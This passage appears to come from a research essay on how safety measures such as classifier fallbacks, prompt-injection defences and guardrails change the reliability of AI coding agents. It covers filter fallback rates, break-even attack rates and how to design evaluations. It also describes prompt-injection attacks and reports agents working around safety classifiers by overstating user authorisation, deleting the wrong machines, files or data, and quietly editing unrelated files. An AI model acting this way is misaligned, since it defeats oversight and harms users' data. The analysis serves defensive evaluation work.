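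The June system card reports that in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials, the filter triggered and Opus 4.8 handled the rest of the run. That is more than four times the upper limit of the launch figure for sessions. Terminal work evidently produces far more flags than an average session, as one would expect if flags depend on the topic.

The weaker model alone may not account for Fable's loss on this benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it ran every trial from the start. If the flagged trials were typical ones and Opus did as well on them as usual, Fable should have scored

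$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 = 86.9$$

Its actual score of 84.3% implies that only about 70% of the switched runs succeeded. The flagged tasks may have been especially hard for Opus, which is far behind Mythos on cybersecurity. Continuing another model's half-finished work may also be harder than starting fresh. The 2.6-point shortfall could also be due to chance, since Anthropic ran only about 445 trials per model. Running Opus 4.8 from the start on just the flagged tasks would show whether the switch itself lowers the success rate.

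The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is larger, at 5.1 points. Fable 5.1 averaged 55.8% over 990 trials and Mythos 5.1 averaged 60.9% over 660, with standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. If the filters had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 25. The three-point gap between the earlier models could easily be chance. The public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, which is 2.5 points above Anthropic's own figure of 42.0%, a difference almost as large as the gap between those models.

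Filters could plausibly explain the 5.1-point gap. The benchmark's 66 tasks include computational biology and GPU performance work, which are close to topics the biology and AI-development classifiers cover. But the card gives no fallback rate for this benchmark. If every flag ended the run, flags in about 8% of trials would account for the gap. Opus 5, which takes over flagged biology and AI-development requests, scored 52.3% by itself. If it replaced Fable from the first step on typical tasks, the filters would have to trigger in about 59% of trials to produce the same gap. The fallback rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 falls between these two figures.

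Fable kept a smaller share of successes on the terminal benchmarks than on SWE-bench, but this difference doesn't measure how fallbacks compound over longer tasks. The benchmarks also differ in subject, which largely determines the content the filter checks. To measure compounding, Anthropic would have to report fallbacks for tasks on the same topic, grouped by the number of steps required.

Published scores can also leave out the worst losses. In June, Anthropic reported no separate result for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. The cybersecurity classifiers block that type of task. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many sessions it was given.

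Most customers can't choose Mythos, so their alternative to a filtered Fable is an Opus model, which Fable usually outperforms. The news report *Behold Mythos!* (2026) says that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 with fallback four points above Opus 4.8 on its overall index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a fifth of trials fell back, the advantage was only 1.6 points.

For security work, it can make sense to start with a different model. Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the filter keeps triggering. For customers whose security work can't run on Fable, Anthropic recommends Opus 5, with access through its verification program. Starting with a different model also avoids switching models in the middle of a run.

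### Alignment after a fallback

A replacement model can be less capable and also behave differently. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations per model with the filters on. In each, another AI model set up scenarios to draw out bad behaviour. Fallback made results slightly worse on several measures because the conversation continued with a less aligned model.

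The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fallback. Fable 5.1 ran with every classifier and could switch models, while Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers and could only continue or stop. The test also measured undesirable behaviour, not whether the agent finished its work. Still, a developer who has tested Fable for reckless file deletions or false reports of success should repeat those tests on the fallback model, because that model may complete the task.

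In earlier tests, which ran about 440 investigations aimed at misuse, each limited to 50 actions, the filters made Fable 5 fall back to Opus in more than half of the conversations. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 or other recent models.

A fallback may also do less damage than weakening the original model. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of Fable 5's hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures. Opus 4.8 is weaker than Fable, but it reasons normally.

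### After a block

A block stops the model but doesn't undo its work. In the bug fix, the edit from step 18 is still on disk, and a test process may still be running. If the block comes partway through a response, the scaffold may receive an incomplete command, which it should discard.

Anthropic's API doesn't return a refusal as an error, so a scaffold that checks only for error codes could record a half-finished repair as done. The response also identifies which classifier fired, as Heloir Yan points out, so a scaffold that checks for refusals can save the agent's progress and choose what to do next.

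Some blocks are harder to recover from because certain classifiers end the conversation without a fallback. An anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 questions to Fable 5 and found that a blocked question produced a hard error in Claude Code. The tester warns that such an error in a subagent can halt the parent session. If so, a flag on a minor subtask could stop the whole workflow.

Resending the same request usually fails because the filter reads the same conversation each time. Anthropic advises users to edit the message before retrying. An unattended scaffold could instead start a new conversation with a summary of the work so far, leaving out the file that triggered the filter. If the agent needs that file, the scaffold could give only the subtask that requires it to an Opus model and return the result to Fable.

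Blind retries can also cost money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for blocks by its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers even if the model has produced no output. Its stated reason is that false alarms are rarest in these categories. Cybersecurity isn't among them, which suggests that the filter most likely to affect a coding agent raises false alarms more often.

Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. This suits supervised work, because the user can edit the request and stay on the stronger model, but an overnight run would sit idle until morning. Even with switching on, Opus's own filters may also block the request, so an unattended agent needs a way to handle a second refusal.

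When a fallback succeeds, developers can see the model change in the response or in a session event. A scaffold can use that signal to rerun the tests, require approval before the new model deletes anything, or mark the result for review. It can also record which steps each model handled. Without that record, a developer looking into a failed run might blame Fable for a mistake that Opus made.

The scaffold, rather than the agent, should handle blocks, using fixed rules that the agent can't change, because an agent trained to persist may treat a filter as one more failed command. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

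## Safety measures that make workflows more reliable

An agent without safeguards can also fail. In the date-function bug fix, it might obey a comment planted under the bug report and upload the project's passwords, or delete the only copy of a file while cleaning up after its tests. Either run would be a failure even if the patch passed every hidden test. A safety measure that lowers success on harmless runs can therefore raise success overall if attacks and irreversible mistakes are common enough or do enough damage.

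### The break-even attack rate

Suppose an agent meets a planted instruction in a share $q$ of its runs. It completes the user's task in a share $c$ of clean runs and a share $a$ of attacked ones, so its expected success rate is

$$S(q) = (1-q)\,c + q\,a$$

Write $c_0$ and $a_0$ for the undefended agent and $c_1$ and $a_1$ for the defended one. The two do equally well when $(1-q)(c_0-c_1) = q(a_1-a_0)$, which means that the defence gains as much on attacked runs as it loses on clean ones. Solving for $q$ gives the break-even attack rate:

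$$q^* = \frac{c_0-c_1}{(c_0-c_1)+(a_1-a_0)}$$

*Kairos* (2026) reports success rates on AgentDojo for several defences, both with and without attacks. Its own system holds back suspicious actions until a second model has judged them. With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, this system lowered success from 87.0% to 84.6% without attacks and raised it from 72.0% to 76.5% under attack. At those rates, it improves overall success only if more than about 35% of tasks are attacked, since $2.4/(2.4+4.5) \approx 0.35$. Most agents probably never face attacks that often.

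This calculation leaves out much of the benefit. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) defines success under attack as the share of user tasks solved while planted text is present, so an agent that pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker still counts as successful. To include the harm, let $h$ be the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeds, and let each of those runs cancel out $H$ completed tasks. The term $H(h_0-h_1)$ is then added to the denominator. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, and $H=10$ is only an example.

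| Defence | Clean success | Success under attack | Attacker succeeds | Break-even, completed tasks only | Break-even, $H=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 72.0% | 28.3% | – | – |
| Classifier that detects injections | 50.5% | 29.8% | 2.9% | never | 15% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 86.3% | 77.1% | 14.4% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Marking outside text as data | 83.8% | 69.7% | 30.8% | never | never |
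| Progent (limits on tool calls, derived from the task) | 82.1% | 70.2% | 5.4% | never | 2% |
| CaMeL (a program fixed before the task starts) | 40.4% | 37.0% | 0.4% | never | 16% |
| Kairos | 84.6% | 76.5% | 1.3% | 35% | 0.9% |

Someone who cares only about finishing tasks would rarely install Kairos, but it might be worth using for an agent that handles payments, even if fewer than 1% of runs were attacked. CaMeL stops almost every attack but makes sense only where attacks are frequent or very damaging.

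The clean rates are rough because the researchers ran each configuration once, and 2.4 points is about two of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. If two more tasks had succeeded with Kairos, the break-even rate would have been about 7% instead of 35%, and if two more had failed, it would have been about 50%.

The results also depend on the attack, and most of these tests use fixed wording, which a defence can learn to spot. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model rewrite each planted instruction using only reports of whether earlier versions had worked. The classifier PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Attacks also worked much more often when the user's request let the content the agent found determine what it did. In the same kind of test, the Kairos researchers found that attacks succeeded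 in 8.8% of cases with their system and 52.4% without it.

Some newer models are harder to attack, so defences have less to prevent. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against an undefended Qwen-Max agent but only 0.8% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A light pair of defences still lowered each model's success rate on tasks without attacks by 15 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that loss is hard to justify unless its users face cleverer attacks or very damaging failures.

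### Longer tasks meet more attacks

The attack rate $q$, like the chance of a filter flag, probably grows with task length, because longer tasks usually involve reading more outside material. Suppose each item independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a planted instruction. An agent would have to read about 430 items to reach the 35% break-even rate for Kairos, but only about nine to reach the 0.9% rate. A defence could therefore be worth using on a long task even if it isn't on a short one.

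That conclusion assumes that the defence reduces success no more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which may not be true. On AgentDyn, where an agent discovers what it has to do as it works, Kairos barely changed success without attacks (51.7%, compared with 53.3% undefended). Under attack, success was 37.1%, compared with a published 55.5% for the undefended agent. The researchers attribute this loss to held actions that later steps depended on. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their success, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%.

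This comes close to measuring compounding directly. But the defence partly determines the number of holds, and tasks with several holds may also involve actions that are harder to judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### Controlling what untrusted text can influence

CaMeL and Kairos limit what the model can do if a planted instruction fools it, without changing the model's weights or activations. The main technique is information-flow control, which labels data and tracks those labels as the agent works.

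*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes two kinds of label. One records whether data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Anything the model writes after reading both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a set of rules. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the agent decided on it before untrusted text entered its input. It also allows the agent to send data if every recipient has permission to read it.

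With labels alone, opening one email from a stranger could restrict the agent for the rest of the task. Some systems therefore replace untrusted text with a named placeholder. The main model can pass the placeholder to a tool without seeing the contents, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract something from them. CaMeL fixes its plan before any tool results arrive, so the plan cannot depend on their contents. FIDES, the system that Kolluri and colleagues built on, lets the main model open a placeholder, but everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted.

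These systems work best when the agent can do its job without reading the untrusted text. They suit the bug fix poorly because the agent has to read a stranger's bug report to know what is wrong. Under the strict rule, a person would have to approve every edit after that.

More specific rules can reduce this problem. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records which earlier messages and results could have influenced each action. One of its example rules blocks an action only if it sends something outside the computer, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. In the bug fix, that rule would let the agent edit code and run tests but stop it from uploading the passwords. It wouldn't stop the agent from following a planted instruction to delete the repository, because deleting it sends nothing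 out. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE matched the security of information-flow control on AgentDojo and let agents complete substantially more tasks. Its guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, so someone has to write the right rules.

### Fewer approvals, more tokens

Earlier information-flow defences reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing defended and undefended agents this way is unfair, because the undefended agent can take any action without asking, while products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before consequential actions. A defence that can prove an action safe removes the need to ask, so Kolluri and colleagues measured how much an agent can do without human approval.

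Let $v(\tau)$ be the number of tool calls in a trajectory $\tau$ that need approval. The first measure adds these up over all the tasks that the agent completes:

$$\text{approval load} = \sum_{i\,\text{completed}} v(\tau_i)$$

The second is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i : \tau_i \text{ completes task } i \text{ and } v(\tau_i)\le k\}\bigr|$$

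TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without human involvement, and TCR@∞ is the usual success rate, which allows as many approvals as the agent needs.

The researchers built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. It tells the model which labels and rules apply, and makes it write a plan before opening a placeholder. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. These are the averages of five runs on AgentDojo with GPT-5:

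| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information-flow control | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels and rules only | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

An overnight run with nobody to approve actions would complete twice as many of these tasks with Prudentia as without information-flow control. Weaker models did worse. With unlimited approvals, GPT-4o completed 61.4% of tasks with Prudentia and 72.2% without information-flow control. Without approvals, it completed 42.5% with Prudentia, 28.0% without information-flow control, and 50.3% with FIDES.

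WASP tests browser agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where attackers have planted instructions in posts. Across four models and both sites, these attacks diverted the basic agent from its task in 15% to 61% of runs. None succeeded against Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. Prudentia completed more tasks than the basic agent in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the eighth. On Reddit, the completion rate for o3-mini rose from 25.0% to 58.3%. This is good evidence that a defence can make attacked workflows more reliable, but the tasks suited Prudentia because the agent only had to comment or upvote, so it never needed to read the planted text.

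Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing real users, that people would accept legitimate actions and reject malicious ones. They note that users who see too many requests start approving them without looking. Endorsing a whole email reduces the number of requests, but one careless endorsement could let through every action requested in it.

Prudentia can also use more tokens and time. With GPT-4o, it cost about four to ten times as much per AgentDojo task as the agent with labels and rules only. With o4-mini, the average number of turns rose from 2.6 to 7.9 on banking tasks and from 6.5 to 12.3 on travel tasks. Under a ten-step limit like the one Li and Zhao used, many of those travel runs would time out. On WASP, the number of turns barely changed. Moving protection outside the model avoids the damage that retraining can do, but it adds steps and approvals, and someone has to write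 the rules.

### Simple limits and stacked defences

Limiting an agent's tools can help without any apparent trade-off. AgentDojo includes a filter that uses a model to choose the relevant tools based on the user's request before the agent starts, so an agent fixing a date function would probably have no tool for sending email. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for GPT-4o on 76 tasks. Success without attacks was 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without it, while success under attack was 56.1% with the filter and 51.0% without it. The difference without attacks is only about two tasks, but there is no sign that the filter reduced success.

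An injection classifier cut clean success on the same tasks to 42.1%. *PIPETTE* (2026) suggests that detectors reduce success so much because they discard the entire flagged tool result, including data the user's task needs. With the paper's own trained defence, which ignores the planted instruction, Qwen3.6-27B completed about one fewer of 97 clean tasks, a loss similar to Meta SecAlign's.

Adding more defences doesn't necessarily add protection. *DefenseComposer* tested combinations on an agent built on Gemini-2.5-Flash. With a tool filter and markers around outside text, the agent completed 77.5% of clean tasks, 2.5 points below the undefended agent, and fixed attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time. A stack of four other defences blocked every fixed attack, but the agent completed just 2 of 40 clean tasks. Attacks designed for each combination succeeded 8% of the time in both cases.

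Thirty of the four-defence stack's 38 failures were traced to interactions between the defences. In a related case, one defence added a string of symbols to external text, which turned the file number "3" into "3SPM#@&#+". The agent passed this to a tool, which reported that no such file existed. Exempting file numbers solved the problem. In the four-defence stack, recording where each piece of text came from raised the success rate without attacks from 5% to 35%, and attacks fixed in advance still failed.

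### Destructive actions

An agent can do irreversible harm even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a run. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

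On a test of whether models preserve such edits and avoid destructive actions, scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.70, 0.75 and then 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. If the score is the share of cases handled safely, failures fell by nearly a third over the four models. But the models differ in much more than this training, and the last one gained only 0.01 over its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and added instructions to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

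Anthropic compared two of its models by restarting them partway through coding sessions chosen because they contained destructive actions. *Claude Code*, a page of notes on the company's system card, gives destructive action rates of about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for Claude Mythos Preview on sessions that Opus had started. The two models differed greatly in how recklessly they acted, but the comparison doesn't show that safety training caused the difference.

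Newer models aren't always more careful. According to *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. In one test, a user asked it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. It couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead. After release, developers reported losing files and whole databases, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

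OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said the file deletions most commonly happened when users gave the model full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and delete the real one by mistake. Codex's default sandbox restricts edits to the project folder, so it should keep such a command from deleting files elsewhere, regardless of why the model issued it.

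Kairos goes further by making some actions reversible. When it holds a file change, it writes the change to a separate layer while the agent carries on. The original files change only if the system approves the action. Otherwise, it discards the change, notifies the agent that the action didn't happen, and prompts it to continue with the rest of the task. This protects files from mistaken deletions without ending the run.

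Scaffold instructions that encourage agents to keep going helped GPT-5.5 finish authorised tasks in OpenClaw, but *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that such instructions can also override an agent's decision to stop before doing harm. Ordinary success rates may not reveal this harm. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks while appearing to complete their work.

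*AgentGuard* (2026) weighs prevented harm against lost work more directly. It added 15 guardrails to a coding agent, and three reviewers compared 300 runs with how the agent behaved without the guardrails. The guardrails prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, 100 of which lost no harmless work. They made 32 other runs worse, mostly by blocking harmless work. This balance is favourable, but the benefit would probably be much smaller in ordinary coding because abnormal actions were so common in these runs.

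The audit by Rahman and colleagues suggests a much lower rate, at most about two irreversible actions per hundred runs. A guardrail that prevented half of them but left two more tasks per hundred unfinished would be worthwhile only if one irreversible action did more damage than two unfinished tasks. That is almost certainly true of deleting a production database, but not of deleting a scratch file.

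## Testing an intervention on whole workflows

A researcher can test whether an intervention causes compounding losses by running the same agent on the same tasks with the intervention on and off, then checking whether the performance gap widens as the tasks get longer. Both versions need the same model, scaffold, tools and step limit, and every run should start from a fresh copy of the files. With a hosted model, alternating between the versions also helps, so that any change the provider makes affects both.

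Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero to make runs reproducible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the results noisier. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At zero temperature, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions. For an agent, zero temperature can also exaggerate the harm from a refusal by making retries more likely to be refused too, as Li and Zhao's experiment suggests.

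At normal sampling temperatures, one run per task can mislead. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others didn't. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. How much an intervention reduces reliability may also depend on the set-up, so it is worth testing the agent with and without it under both a tight step limit and a generous one. If the intervention lowers performance only under the tight limit, it was mostly slowing the agent down.

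### Fixing task length in advance

Suppose every task needs ten steps and the unmodified agent solves 90% of them. An intervention makes the agent get stuck in a fifth of its runs, which continue to a forty-step limit and fail, but doesn't affect the rest. Success falls from 90% to 72%. A researcher who grouped the runs by how long they lasted, as Li and Zhao did, would find no loss among the ten-step runs and a total loss among the forty-step ones. They might conclude that the intervention harms only long tasks, even though every task needed just ten steps.

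*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, describes an extreme case of a run that was long because the agent failed. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

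The length of a HORIZON task, by contrast, is the minimum number of actions needed to complete it, which doesn't depend on the agent. According to Wang and colleagues, a different group, researchers can get this minimum from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task, or a formal specification. Buying headphones under $200 has a length of eight, however many actions an agent takes. For repository repairs, the shortest of many successful runs by the unmodified agent would give a rough estimate of the minimum, if those runs are separate from the test.

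Inserting necessary steps, such as a permission check before a file edit, works better than joining separate tasks when lengthening a task to test for compounding, because the later steps depend on the inserted ones. Comparing short and long versions of the same task is also better than comparing different tasks, since the long ones may be harder for reasons other than length.

### What single-step loss predicts

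Recall that $R(n)$ is the modified agent's success rate on $n$-step tasks divided by the unmodified agent's. An intervention can cause a loss once per task, for example by refusing at the start, and a further loss at every step. If these losses are independent,

$$\ln R(n) = \alpha + \beta n$$

where $\alpha$ is the one-off loss and $\beta$ the loss per step, both negative when the intervention does harm. Suppose the modified agent keeps 95% of its successes on ten-step tasks. The table shows what should happen on longer tasks if the whole loss is of one kind or the other.

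| Steps the task needs | $R(n)$ if the loss occurs once per task | $R(n)$ if it occurs at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

If the measured ratios fall below the last column, the steps do more damage together than they would separately. The agent may be repeating its errors, or the intervention may have made it worse at recovering from them. Ratios that fall between the columns suggest a mixture of one-off and per-step losses, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

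Small errors in the short-task measurement become large errors in the prediction. If the true ratio at ten steps were 0.93, the per-step prediction for eighty steps would be 0.56, whereas a ratio of 0.97 would give 0.78. The short tasks therefore need many runs too.

It is more practical to estimate single-step loss from short tasks than to measure it directly by switching the intervention on for only one step of each run. If the intervention turned 0.5% of successes into failures at that step, an agent's success rate would fall only from 60% to 59.7%, and detecting that drop would take about 420,000 runs of each version.

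### What to log

A success rate doesn't show why runs failed. The next table gives invented results for 1,000 runs each of an agent with no intervention, with a steering vector, and with a filter that rejects some bug reports on the first exchange.

| Result | No intervention | Steering | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified successes | 600 | 550 | 550 |
| Runs that submitted a wrong patch | 320 | 345 | 294 |
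| Runs that reached the step limit | 80 | 105 | 73 |
| Runs that the filter blocked | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 500 | 500 | 458 |
| Share of those runs that still succeeded | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Both interventions reduced the number of successful runs by 50. The filter eliminates the same fraction of successes at every task length because it acts only at the start. A narrower trigger or a fallback model would help. The steered agent makes a mistake in as many runs as before but recovers in fewer of them, so its losses are likely to grow on longer tasks. Better tests in the repository might help the steered agent, but they wouldn't prevent the filter's blocks.

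To produce a table like this, the scaffold has to record each action, the model that produced it and the result. It also has to record refusals, rejected commands, retries, blocks and their categories, fallbacks and why the run ended. Retries need to be counted separately, because an agent that makes the same malformed call ten times has only one problem. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which evaluated 13 models as tool-using agents on long tasks, also measures how safely a model behaves after it has refused something.

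Measuring success requires an independent check, such as hidden tests, because the final message can be wrong or may not come from the agent. After 25 of the 26 content-filter crashes in the *Dependable Long-Horizon* study's collection, the scaffold printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers blamed 21 of these 25 failures on an agent other than the one that crashed, usually the web-browsing agent.

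A run can pass every test and still do harm. One agent that Rahman and colleagues studied ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and got credit for solving the task. The log should record irreversible actions separately from whether the task succeeded.

### Controls

An on-off comparison shows that an intervention changed the results, but its safety content may not be the cause. Each type of intervention needs a different control.

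For steering, the control is a random vector of the same size. If random vectors damage the agent's work as much as the refusal vector does, then disturbing the activations is the problem, and a better refusal vector won't solve it. Li and Li used 59 random vectors in each of their stricter tests. If the intended vector beats all 59, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 60, or 1.7%. Repeating this with 1,500 full agent runs per vector would take 88,500 runs, so a workflow test would have to use only a few random vectors.

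Vectors of equal size can differ in how strongly they affect the model. *SteerCheck* (2026) includes interventions matched by KL divergence, which measures how far each one shifts the model's output probabilities. Matching interventions this way would be a useful second control.

For safety training, the control is a copy of the model trained on the same amount of ordinary data for the same number of passes. The responses in both datasets should come from the same source, because training on another model's writing style can do damage by itself. Without this control, researchers could blame the safety examples for a drop in reliability that any further training would have caused.

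The control for a filter is a version that flags exchanges but doesn't act on them. The run continues, so the researcher learns what the filter would have interrupted and whether the agent would have succeeded. If the filter flags 8% of runs and the agent solves half of those, blocking them would lower the success rate by four percentage points. To test a fallback, the researcher should also have the replacement model do the flagged tasks from the beginning. The Terminal-Bench results for Fable and Mythos lack this comparison. With a hosted model, the provider would have to run these controls.

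The result also depends on which decisions the researcher counts. Li and Li report the share of correct decisions that steering made wrong, both among all correct decisions and among only those it acted on. For Phi-3.5-mini, these shares were 20% and 56%. The lower figure measures the harm on that particular set of tasks, and the higher one better indicates what would happen if the trigger fired more often. If a filter fires in 2% of runs and lowers overall success by one percentage point, it has lowered success in the affected runs by 50 points. For a vector that acts at every step, the two figures are the same.

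The test needs checking too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that compared two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance, and tested changes known to have an effect. For workflows, a researcher could have the scaffold corrupt one command in every hundred. A working test should then show $R(n)$ falling as tasks get longer. If the scaffold instead rejects 5% of tasks at the start, the test should show $R(n)$ staying level at 0.95.

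The same method sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. This matters for claims that an intervention doesn't reduce reliability, because a small study may find no significant loss only because it had too few runs. The confidence interval should also rule out any loss the developer would care about.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the intervention lowers success from 60% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs

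$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

independent runs. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation, and can also simulate cases in which two models tend to fail on the same items. With only AgentDojo's 97 tasks, run once each and compared in this way, the drop would have to be about 20 percentage points.

Running 150 tasks ten times each gives 1,500 runs, but they aren't independent, because a hard task tends to fail every time. With $m$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the effective number of runs is

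$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mK}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results due to differences between tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two GPT models up to 64 times per question on GAIA and found values of $\rho$ between 0.30 and 0.77. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the 1,500 runs give about as much information as 234 independent runs, and repeating the same tasks more times could not raise that number above 250. Their formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of runs as if they were independent, so its intervals would be too narrow for conclusions about new tasks.

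*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared ways of giving feedback to coding models on 36 tasks, with 13 repeats of each. Repetition within tasks inflated the variance by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 comparisons for each model were worth about 38 to 195 independent ones.

Pairing recovers much of the lost precision. Instead of comparing two overall averages, the researcher subtracts one version's success rate from the other's on each task, which removes the difficulty that both versions share. With Miller's formula, the smallest drop that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is

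$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_0^2/K + \sigma_1^2/K}{m}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance between tasks in the true effect of the intervention, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the variances between repeated runs of the same task without and with it. The table applies this to 1,500 runs per version, with a success rate near 60% and $\rho = 0.6$. The correlation measures how closely the two versions agree on which tasks are hard.

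| Design | Smallest detectable drop |
|---|---|
| 1,500 tasks once each, unpaired | 5.1 points |
| 150 tasks ten times each, unpaired | 12.8 points |
| 150 tasks ten times each, paired, correlation 0.80 | 6.4 points |
| 150 tasks ten times each, paired, correlation 0.95 | 4.2 points |
| 1,500 tasks once each, paired, correlation 0.95 | 3.3 points |

For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is at least as good as adding repeats, but benchmarks have a limited number of tasks, such as the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used that benchmark to compare two models trained from the same starting point. After pairing their results by task, the noise from random variation in the answers was about six times the noise from the choice of tasks. Repeats help a great deal in such cases. A model with and without a mild intervention should be similar enough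 for repeats to help too. An intervention that ruins performance on security tasks and leaves other tasks unaffected would lower the correlation between the two versions' scores, and the test would need more tasks.

When each version runs each task only once, McNemar's test pairs the results by task and counts only the tasks on which the versions disagree. Suppose the original agent alone solves 12 tasks and the modified one alone solves 4. The test statistic is $(|12-4|-1)^2/16 \approx 3.1$, which is below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. A net loss of eight tasks out of 97 would therefore be weak evidence of harm.

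Showing that a loss grows with task length takes more runs than showing that it exists. Suppose the drop from 60% to 55% occurs on forty-step tasks, and the unmodified agent succeeds on 90% of ten-step tasks. If the loss accumulates evenly over the steps, the modified agent should succeed on about 88% of the ten-step tasks. Distinguishing this from a loss that removes the same fraction of successes at both lengths would require about 3,200 independent runs per version at each length, or nearly 13,000 in total. Pairing would reduce that number, as would testing longer tasks, where the two predictions are further apart.

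### Finding the first mistake

People can't read 13,000 trajectories, so a large test would need an automated judge to mark the first wrong step in each one. The judges that Rahman and colleagues tested usually failed at this, and they did worse on longer trajectories. This is a serious problem for a test of compounding, because if a judge misses more mistakes on longer trajectories, recovery rates at different lengths can't be compared. If the agent also produces trajectories of different lengths with and without the intervention, the difference in missed mistakes could look like an effect of the intervention.

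The judges also had different biases, with some marking correct steps as wrong and others missing real errors. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark, because the model tended to repeat its errors.

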